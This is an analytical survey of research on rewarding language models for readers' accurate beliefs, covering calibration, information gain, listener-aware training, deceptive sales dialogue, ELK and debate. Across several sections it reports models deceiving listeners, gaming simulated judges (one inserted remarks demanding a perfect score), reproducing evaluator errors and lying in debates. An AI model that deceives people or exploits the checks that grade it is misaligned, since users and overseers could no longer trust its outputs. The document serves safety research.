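The table compares the belief-trained model with the model Band and colleagues trained on a statement reward. It gives readers' calibration error and the accuracy of their top answers. Human readers judged 1,008 questions, and Claude acted as the reader in the other question tests.

| Test | Statement reward: accuracy | Statement reward: calibration error | Belief-accuracy reward: accuracy | Belief-accuracy reward: calibration error |
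|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy (general knowledge) | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

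The large differences in calibration are less impressive than they look, because almost any model that expressed doubt sensibly would do better than the model with the statement reward. That model writes everything as fact, so its readers are certain of almost everything, and their calibration error is the share of answers they get wrong. With 59.6% accuracy, for example, the error is 0.404.

A stricter baseline is the same model after summary distillation but before reinforcement learning. Human readers of that model's paragraphs were 57.4% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.163. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from teaching the model to report its own consistency. The belief-accuracy reward then cut the remaining error by slightly less than a third, to 0.116. With the simulated reader, which answered more than 11,000 TriviaQA questions, the error fell from 0.166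 to 0.108 and accuracy rose by almost four points. The reward's contribution is therefore modest but probably real.

The model had trained only on trivia. It stayed well calibrated on Jeopardy questions, which are similar, but much less so on science questions. On biomedical questions, its readers' confidence was still far from their accuracy. The biographies were a new kind of task because every claim counted, not just the answer to one question. Claude split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Accuracy rose partly because the belief-trained model made more claims that were true but imprecise.

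GPT-4, a much larger model, answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without special instructions, but its calibration error was 0.220, twice that of the small belief-trained model. When the researchers showed GPT-4 eight examples of merged paragraphs with confidence statements, its calibration error fell to 0.119. So for a capable model, good examples may achieve much of what this training does.

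These results date from 2024, and Llama 2 7B was small even then. Researchers have since used parts of the idea, usually replacing the reader's graded beliefs with something easier to measure. Damani and colleagues' 2025 reward scores the system's own stated confidence. Other researchers record only whether a listener accepts an answer, or measure what the system learns from the user.

### Calibration without information

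If one in five cold remedies works, a system rewarded only for its readers' calibration could teach them to answer "20%" about every remedy, which would be calibrated but useless. Band and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, since a model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have a calibration error of zero. They therefore also plotted confidence against accuracy, and found that the trained model used a wide range of confidence levels and that its confidence was usually close to its accuracy.

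An invented example shows what calibration leaves out. Of 100 remedies, 20 work. One reader gives every remedy 20%. Another has read something useful and gives 20 of the remedies 60% and the other 80 remedies 10%. In the first group 12 work, and in the second group 8 do, so this reader is perfectly calibrated too. But the second reader's average log score is −0.39, compared with −0.50 for the first, and the difference is a measure of what they know. In general, if many forecasts are averaged,

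average log score = score of the base rate + information − miscalibration

The information term measures how much an observer can learn about the outcome from a reader's forecast. It is zero for someone who always gives the same number. Miscalibration is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast probabilities and how often the answers turn out true. A reward based on the log score therefore encourages the system to inform its readers as well as calibrate them.

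### Rewarding what the reader learned

The log score grades the belief a reader ends up with, including whatever they knew before. If a reader already gives the truth 95%, a system earns almost the maximum for telling them nothing. To reward learning, a developer can subtract the score of the reader's earlier forecast, f₀(x):

information gain = log f(x, z)_y − log f₀(x)_y = log( f(x, z)_y / f₀(x)_y )

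If a text raises the probability that a reader assigns to the truth from 20% to 40%, the gain is log 2, or 0.69. Raising it from 40% to 80% earns the same amount, and lowering it from 40% to 20% loses that amount.

For a given reader and question, the same text maximises both this reward and the plain log score. The reader formed f₀ before the system wrote anything, so the second term is the same for every text, and subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. In the cold supplement example, the user started at 70% and the evidence supported 20%, so the starting belief had an expected log score of −1.03. The expected information gains are −0.83 for the reply that the supplement works, +0.34 for the accurate "20%", +0.53 for the flat denial and −0.30 for the single favourable trial. The four replies rank in the same order as before, with the exaggerated denial still first. But zero now represents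 saying nothing, so the negative gains show that two of the replies did harm.

The two rewards differ when the system has some choice of reader or subject. Suppose an educational app decides which topic to explain next. It does best under the plain log score by choosing topics its users already understand, and under information gain by choosing topics where it can teach them most. Information gain is also fairer for comparing systems with different audiences, because a system doesn't get credit for having well-informed users.

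Over a conversation, the gains from each turn add up to the gain from the whole. Writing b_t for the user's credence in the truth after turn t,

(log b₁ − log b₀) + (log b₂ − log b₁) + … + (log b_T − log b_{T−1}) = log b_T − log b₀

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward depends only on the first and last beliefs. If a user's credence in the truth goes from 30% to 50%, back to 40% and then up to 80%, the rewards for the three turns are 0.51, −0.22 and 0.69. They add up to 0.98, the same as the reward for going straight from 30% to 80%.

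This gives a developer feedback on each turn without giving the system an incentive to mislead the user first and correct them later. If the system first lowers the user's credence to 10%, it loses 1.10. If it then raises the credence to 80%, it gains 2.08, so the total is still 0.98. A reward that counted only the improvements would be higher for this detour. But the terms cancel exactly only if every turn has equal weight. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, and a system could then gain by raising a user's confidence early and letting it fall again.

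Band and colleagues' experiment can't show how much its readers learned in this sense, because the researchers did not record what they believed beforehand.

### Agents that learn about their users

Several papers from 2026 use rewards called "information gain" or something similar, but most of these measure what an AI agent learns. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask customers questions when a request was unclear. The model's reward is the log-probability of the customer's true goal after the question and answer, minus the log-probability before. This is almost the same as the formula for readers, except that the probabilities are those of the model asking the questions. An AI travel agent trained this way might learn a customer's dates and budget without telling the customer anything about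 fares.

Deng and colleagues also tested a version of the reward that doesn't subtract the earlier log-probability. Agents trained with the full reward completed 17.8% of the test tasks on average, and those trained with the reduced version completed 12.8%. This seems to contradict the claim that the subtraction makes no difference, especially since the training method compares questions written for the same situation, so anything they share should cancel. The difference may be chance, because it amounts to only three or four tasks in each test set (115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks). The two versions may also have differed in how they treated the option of not asking a question.

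*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* likewise rewards changes in the probability that an agent gives to the correct solution. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is further from rewarding true belief. It compares the probability of the agent's next action with and without the user's reply, and rewards the agent if the reply made a difference. On this measure alone, a false reply that changes the agent's plan can earn as much reward as a true one, although the researchers combine it with a reward for completing the task.

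A developer could adapt these rewards to users by replacing the agent's probabilities with the user's. The formula is easy to change, but the user's probabilities are much harder to measure, because developers can calculate an agent's probabilities directly from the model but have to ask users what they believe or simulate the users.

### Listeners who accept or reject

People usually either believe an answer or don't, without assigning it a probability, and they may judge it by its tone as much as by any stated percentage. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), short for listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence, presents a training method built around this kind of listener.

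The researchers had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, Mistral-7B, played the listener and decided whether to accept each answer. It had instructions to ignore its own knowledge, but it found this hard, so the researchers also deleted the answer itself from the text. The listener then had to judge mainly by how confident the rest sounded. They ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

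- Best: the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.
- Worse: the listener rejects a correct answer.
- Worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer.

They then paired better and worse answers to the same question and trained the speaking model to make the better ones more likely.

The ranking favours caution. Suppose the model earns 1 when the listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, 0 when they reject a correct answer, and −1 when they accept a wrong one. Suppose also that listeners always accept confident answers and reject hesitant ones. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model earns 2p − 1 on average by sounding confident and 1 − p by sounding hesitant. Sounding confident therefore earns a higher average reward only when p is above two thirds. Other values in the same order can change this threshold, but it is always above a half. Unlike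 the log score, this scheme doesn't distinguish between an answer that is 70% likely to be correct and one that is 99% likely, because the listener should accept both.

The researchers calculated how often the simulated listener rated a correct answer as more believable than a wrong one. For the untrained Mistral-7B, this was 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Training it only to give correct answers raised the figure to 58%, and LACIE raised it to 74%. LACIE also worked on a model ten times larger, Llama 3 70B, which is larger than the one Band and colleagues used. The figures for Llama 3 70B, in the same order, were 53%, 65% and 80%.

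Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked five people to accept or reject answers from Mistral-7B, leaving out questions whose answers the people already knew. People accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 after. They accepted 31 of 37 correct answers before training and 30 of 37 after. Their judgements improved only because they rejected more of the wrong answers, as the model gave no more correct answers than before. This supports the main idea of rewarding effects on belief, though the test was small and used only one model.

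The trained model often achieved this by declining to answer. In the larger automatic test, Mistral-7B gave no answer to 25% of the questions, up from 1% before training, although none of the training examples had shown it declining. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

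The model also learned to sound confident when it was right, and answered one question about Pearl Harbor with "Duh". The ranking depends only on whether the answer is correct and whether the listener accepts it, so nothing else in the text has to be true. If a model invents a memory of studying the subject at school, and this persuades the listener to accept a correct answer, the outcome still ranks among the best.

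### Speakers with something to sell

In all these experiments, the system had nothing to gain from the reader's mistakes. A sales assistant or fundraiser wants the listener to do something, and a false belief may help. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such speakers mislead their listeners. They had models talk to each other in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two players dividing up a set of objects.

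In the house setting, there are five facts, such as whether the house has a garage. Each fact φ_i is 1 if true and 0 if false, and b_i is what the listener believes about it. The distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth is the sum of the gaps |φ_i − b_i|. The researchers define belief misalignment as the change in this distance, divided by the number n of turns the speaker takes:

belief misalignment = (distance after the conversation − distance before it) / n

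The score is positive if the listener ended up further from the truth and negative if they ended up closer. It resembles information gain with the sign reversed, and here too the sum of the changes from turn to turn depends only on the listener's first and last beliefs.

In one conversation, the buyer starts with two false beliefs and still has two after the first recorded turn, one after the second and none after the third. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67, which correctly indicates that the seller informed the buyer. An older measure, deceptive regret, adds up the size of every change of belief, whatever its direction, so it gives this honest seller a score of 2, which is high on its usual range of 0 to 2.5.

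The formula has some weaknesses as a reward. It measures distance by absolute gaps, which are not a proper scoring rule, although this does no harm when the designers know all the facts for certain, as they do here. Because the formula also divides by n, two new false beliefs score 1.0 if the speaker creates them in two turns but 0.2 if it takes ten, so a dishonest speaker could lower its score by talking longer.

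Because the formula measures change, it also scores a speaker zero for leaving an existing false belief alone. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a charity worker who avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. They present the positive score of 0.25 as proof that their measure detects such omissions. But the donor already believed that the charity had helped 100 children, so that belief added nothing to the score. The score came from two other facts, including the charity's plan for a community kitchen, which the worker had described correctly throughout but the donor had somehow stopped believing in. Used as a reward, the formula still favours speaking up, because correcting a false belief earns a negative score, which is better than the zero for silence.

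To see whether the measure matches what people mean by deception, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They then calculated the correlation between these ratings and each of five automatic measures, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret (size of all belief changes) | 0.738 |
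| Share of statements a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Degree of deceptiveness, as rated by a model | 0.584 |

With only 60 conversations, the difference between the top two measures could easily be due to chance. But both track the listener's beliefs, and both did better than the three based on the speaker's statements. This suggests that people judge deception partly by what the listener ends up believing.

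The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to play the house seller, using about 9,700 conversations. They tried several training methods and goals. The task reward measures how well the seller does its job, and belief misalignment scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
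| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained against belief misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper describes its main result, a fall from 0.49 to 0.11, as a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. Before rescaling, scores in the house setting ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled them linearly, 0.49 corresponds to about −0.27 and 0.11 to about −0.84. Both scores are negative, which would mean that even the standard model left buyers better informed on average than before, and that the trained model informed them about three times as much per turn. The improvement would still be large, but the percentage would not mean that training removed three quarters of the seller's lies.

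Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in performance. Some loss is expected, because an honest seller should persuade fewer people to view a house that doesn't suit them. But the model trained only for task reward also scored 0.40, so the training itself may have caused much of the drop. The model that imitated filtered conversations kept its task reward at 0.52 and still reduced belief misalignment to 0.25. Honesty may therefore lower a seller's task reward by less than the fall to 0.40 suggests.

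The seller with no incentive to sell scored best on belief misalignment. When a developer rewards both viewings and accurate beliefs, the weights determine whether a lie increases the total reward. Suppose a viewing adds 1 point and each new false belief subtracts 0.2. A lie that creates one false belief and raises the chance of a viewing by 30 percentage points then adds 0.3 points on average and subtracts 0.2, so training will encourage it.

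Other results from the same experiments raise doubts about the measure. In the house setting, it rated the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B as more misleading when told to be honest (0.75) than when told to lie (0.47). The smaller 8B version showed the same pattern (0.65 and 0.50). Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that telling a model to be honest may backfire, much as people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it. It is at least as likely that the simulated buyer's beliefs poorly matched what a person would have concluded. GPT-4o mini behaved as expected, scoring 0.30 when told to be honest and 0.39 when told to lie.

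The buyer was also credulous by design. The researchers' formal model of the listener assumes that the speaker's statements are very probably true, and the model playing the buyer was not told to suspect the seller. The seller could therefore correct such a buyer's false belief just by telling the truth. Real house buyers expect sellers to exaggerate, so an honest seller would also have to convince them that it was not exaggerating.

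## Whose beliefs are measured, and how the measurement fails

A belief-accuracy reward is calculated from the probability a reader gives each possible answer and an answer key that identifies the right one. In the trivia experiment by Band and colleagues, a model simulated the reader during training and a public dataset supplied the key. To use such a reward more widely, developers need probabilities from real people and answer keys for questions that no quiz covers. An error in either input changes what the system learns.

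### Simulated readers and real ones

Human readers' forecasts in that experiment closely matched those of a simulated reader. But Band and colleagues were interested in users who rely heavily on the system, so they told both the human readers and the simulated one to ignore what they already knew. The match therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the forecasts of people who already have an opinion, distrust the source or only skim the text.

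Real readers also respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

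Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% for the longest and 57% for the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence. When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched that confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The answers people chose themselves were still no more accurate.

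A surrogate reader that copies stated percentages would miss the effect of length. Suppose a long answer gives a claim a 60% probability, but its length and fluency lead a real reader to believe the claim with 80% confidence. If such claims are true 60% of the time, the surrogate's expected log score is −0.67 and the real reader's is −0.78. The system receives the surrogate's score, so it has no incentive to cut the padding.

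Simulated readers can also be swayed by things that probably wouldn't sway a person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and they rated their agreement after every message. About half barely changed their minds. The rest shifted by about 44 points out of 100 on average, with large changes early on and a partial drift back. The researchers then tested simulated readers with a persuader that only repeated, each turn, that the claim was true or false. An ordinary language model acting as the reader shifted more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its belief went from 3% to 92% after repetition but stayed at 3% after real arguments.

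When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the one that just repeated itself came second with the ordinary simulated reader. It came last with a reader of their own design, which kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by a fixed rule. Training a system against the ordinary reader could therefore teach it to repeat itself. The researchers did not test bare repetition on people, so it is only a plausible assumption that people would resist it.

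The researchers' own simulated reader is a possible remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. A language model judge scored that reader's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated reader. But when the researchers compared the simulated readers' beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions, the average error was 0.143 for their reader and 0.145 for the ordinary one. They describe this as a pilot result.

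A more capable model doesn't reliably make a better stand-in for a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people who played the same role in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, pushed back less when the system made a mistake, and rated the conversations more favourably. The best of 31 simulators scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 93 against one another. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was not much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at simulating particular users.

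In the cold supplement example, a cooperative surrogate would accept the accurate "20%", and the developer would wrongly conclude that users believed it. If the surrogate instead discounted the reply as the real user does, the reward would favour the exaggerated denial. Simulating users more accurately therefore improves the measurement but doesn't by itself make the system more honest.

### Reported beliefs and lasting beliefs

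Even if real readers replace the surrogate, the developer still sees only what those readers report. Moore and colleagues point out that asking people the same question repeatedly can change their answers or encourage them to stay consistent. A reader may also type the number they have just read without believing it. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge makes this more likely, because it asks for the forecast that the text supports, which may differ from what the reader thinks.

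Where the answer is known, a developer could encourage honest reports by paying readers according to a proper scoring rule. Moore and colleagues could not do this because most of their claims were matters of opinion. For one group, they instead used decisions from the participants' own lives, hoping that people would answer carefully about something that mattered to them.

A belief may also fade after the measurement. Suppose readers initially assign the truth a probability of 40%. A vivid explanation raises this to 80%, but it falls to 50% after a month. A plainer explanation raises it to 70%, where it stays. The immediate information gain is 0.69 for the vivid explanation and 0.56 for the plainer one. After a month, the gains are 0.22 and 0.56, so the ranking reverses.

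Moore and colleagues used conversations of at most ten minutes in their main experiments, and they leave the question of how long the changes last to future work. They cite earlier experiments in which the effects of a conversation lasted for weeks, so the changes won't necessarily fade. A delayed measurement would show whether the changes last for a particular system, but it would slow training, and by then readers would also have learned things from other sources.

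### Where the answer key comes from

Quiz datasets are the easiest source of right answers and contain tens of thousands of them. They cover questions that somebody thought worth asking and that have short, settled answers. They leave out questions whose answer depends on the person asking, such as whether to take a particular medicine, and those whose answer has changed since the quiz was written. Marking a quiz still requires some judgement, because the marking program has to determine whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. In the trivia part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues found that automatic and human marking agreed on 97% of questions.

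Events settle forecasting questions after the system replies, so the system can't have memorized the answers. But a developer can't wait until 2060 to score a claim about that year's climate, and no event reveals whether a user's cold would have lasted longer without a supplement they took.

Expert consensus can cover that question, since researchers can compare many people who took the supplement with many who didn't. Consensus is little help where experts disagree or have done no research, and on political questions people also dispute who the experts are. It can also be wrong, as it was in 1543, when most astronomers believed the sun went around the earth.

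### When the labels repeat a human mistake

The problem is harder when a system knows more than the people who write the answer key. Christiano and colleagues described this case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which people use a camera to check that a diamond is safe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place, the picture is identical to the one people would see if the diamond were there. A person who labels the answers will therefore write "safe" either way.

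Suppose the system has detected the theft. If its report leaves a reader with a 1% credence that the diamond is safe, its log reward is −4.6, because the answer key contains the labeller's mistake. If it instead reports what the labeller would conclude, it earns almost the maximum reward. The reward therefore trains the system to reproduce human errors, including those it could have corrected.

Training only on cases where the labels are certainly right doesn't solve this problem. In those cases, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude, so the reward can't distinguish between them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this, showing that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even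 if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce a system that imitates human judgement rather than reports what it knows.

One response is to examine the system's internal activity as well as its behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity usually recovered the right answer even when the output was wrong. The researchers could check the results because they had planted the errors themselves, but people who don't know the right answer can't check in this way.

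*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes keeping human feedback but interpreting it according to what the evaluators believed the AI did. It mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. Evaluators watching a video thought the hand had grasped the ball, so they approved. A developer who knew what they believed could count their approval in favour of grasping instead of hovering.

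The method assumes that an evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present. Suppose an evaluator gives a useful report a 3, and gives another useful report a −2 because they notice a fabricated citation in it. The fabricated citation is then worth −5. A third useful report also has a fabricated citation, but it is long and the evaluator misses the problem, so they give it a 3. A developer who knows what the evaluator missed can correct this score to −2 before training on it.

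This requires the developer to know a good deal about the evaluator. The developer needs one model that recognizes all the features people care about, and another that misses whatever the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré call the second requirement the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model. But a model may imitate a person's answers while still representing the truth internally. Evaluators must also notice each kind of fault at least sometimes. If they never spotted an invented citation, no score would reflect how much they object to one, and the developer could not work it out. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

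Evaluators' beliefs about what a system can do affect their feedback too. A person who overestimates a self-driving car's abilities may prefer a short route along a cliff to a longer, safer one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs about a system's abilities, and thereby their preferences. So a model of the evaluator would have to include these beliefs as well.

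### High scores without informed readers

Even with honest readers and a correct answer key, a system can score well by teaching only what the test covers. For example, a system that writes leaflets about medicines might be rewarded when readers then know the right dose. It would learn to explain the dose clearly, but might drop the warning about alcohol because including it earns no reward. Band and colleagues' training requests had this weakness because they almost gave away the reader's question. Questions that the system can't predict from the request would help. Even their biography test didn't penalize the system for leaving something out.

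A system can also exploit errors in the surrogate reader. A surrogate built from a large language model has already learned a lot of trivia in training, and it was hard to keep the simulated listener in LACIE from using its own knowledge. A vague sentence about Hiram Percy Maxim's "famous device for guns" might therefore lead a surrogate to assign 95% probability to "silencer", although a person would learn almost nothing from the sentence.

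A surrogate that is accurate on average offers little protection against exploitation. Suppose a judge scores 999 outputs in a thousand correctly but scores the remaining bad one a point higher than the rest. At the optimum of reinforcement learning, with a penalty weight of 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, that extra point multiplies the bad output's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bad outputs would then make up 96% of what the system writes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation and tests a remedy on clinical notes and an artificial sycophancy task. Correcting the judge with expert labels on a sample of the model's ordinary outputs did not stop the exploitation, because the sample rarely included the misjudged cases. It helped to have experts label outputs that training against the judge would make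 common, with extra weight on the rarer ones.

Models trained to imitate people showed similar exploitation in other experiments from 2026. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a model that inserted remarks into a conversation saying that its relationship score should be perfect. Penalising such behaviour when a detector caught it cut the detected rate from 20–25% to nearly zero, although some of the fall could reflect wording that the detector missed. When judges subtracted points for errors, the model wrote short, generic replies with fewer claims to check. The researchers replaced the error counts with a scoring guide and, for one task, also rewarded replies that resembled real ones in length and vocabulary.

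In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of a conversation. When they rewarded it using a language model's scores, the scores rose steadily, but the model gave less and less probability to what people had really said. In a blind test, two human raters never preferred its lines to the real ones. Training it to give the real lines higher probability worked much better, and the raters then chose the best model's lines over the real ones about half the time. The equivalent for a surrogate reader would be to train it to predict the credences real readers report.

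*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy with 283 people. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages to the untrained version 58% of the time. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not help.

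However, Suh and colleagues built their simulator on the approach of an earlier one, UserLM. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM scored 62 out of 100, well below the best general-purpose models. Learning from real messages may therefore help a simulator in open conversation without making it realistic as a customer. Neither experiment measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

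With real users and real events, a system can also make a belief come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the system says so and users believe it, their expected Brier loss is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If it instead warns them that the bank will certainly fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause the failure, which makes their loss zero. A forecaster normally can't change the p(1 − p) term in the expected Brier loss, but here the system can reduce it to zero by changing p, the probability of the event.

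Rewarding information gain makes the incentive stronger. Users who already gave failure a 5% chance learn nothing from the accurate forecast, so its reward is 0, while the reward for the warning that comes true is log(1/0.05), or 3.0. A check on accuracy would not catch this, because the users' belief was correct. The simplest protection is to reward only beliefs about facts that were settled before the conversation, such as quiz answers. But this excludes forecasts, which a developer might have chosen because the system can't have memorized the answers.

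## Debate as a way to lead a judge to the right answer

A belief-accuracy reward requires known correct answers, which people may not have for the hardest questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI systems without them. Two systems debate a question by taking turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. During training, a single model plays both sides and learns how to win debates.

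The judge's verdict is a form of approval, so on its own it has the same weakness as a user's rating. A judge who doesn't notice an invented quotation will reward it. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to point out the fabrication.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose that a debater arguing for the true answer beats one arguing for a false answer with probability w, and that two honest debaters, or two liars, each win half the time. Against an honest opponent, a debater wins with probability 1/2 if it is honest and 1 − w if it lies. Against a liar, it wins with probability w if it is honest and 1/2 if it lies. Honesty is therefore the better choice against either opponent if w is above 1/2, and lying is better if w is below 1/2. A judge who sides with the truth only 55% of the time would still push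 debaters towards honesty, but one who does so 45% of the time would teach them to lie. The value of w can differ between subjects, so the same training might make a system honest about chemistry but dishonest on a question where judges have a favourite answer.

A judge can settle a debate without understanding the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system that writes a large piece of software and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The writer traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one step, and the writer cites the documentation of a library (a package of ready-made code). The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check which version is in use.

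If an argument rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for ten levels, the bottom level has ten billion claims. A debate follows one path down, so the judge checks only one of the claims at the bottom. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes working out who wins many board games.

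In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. But a pixel is easy to check, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists as open questions whether lying is also harder when statements are difficult to verify, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

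*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers asked four models the same questions repeatedly and treated consistent answers as the models' beliefs. An AI judge found the models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the premise. However, when the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's described personality, even if they believed the opposite. A system that believes something false may also defend it as well as an opponent defends the truth. So even where the premise holds, debate encourages systems to say what they believe more directly than it encourages them to say what is true.

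### Flaws that neither side can find

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones can't find every flaw in an argument. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can tell which part is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit Barnes with describing it in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments.

Their example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A debater who claims the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none contains a factor. The opponent knows at least one of these ranges does but has to guess which. If there is one factor to find and the debater keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, an opponent who guesses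 has one chance in 100,000 of choosing the right range in all five of the first five rounds. The judge can't simply side with an opponent who insists there must be a flaw, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution gives the two systems different jobs. A prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction and loses if it was wrong. Human judgement settles the last claim.

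In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor and still give a 0% chance to the claim that all ten contain none. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. The estimator only needs probabilities that the prover can't improve on, which it can give without finding the flaw.

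Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover from profiting on average. They also prove that an honest prover can win, provided it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if there is a fairly small number ρ such that, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose eight out of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion rests on that majority. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, the errors could fall so that two are always wrong, and so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps fails has a ρ of 1,000.

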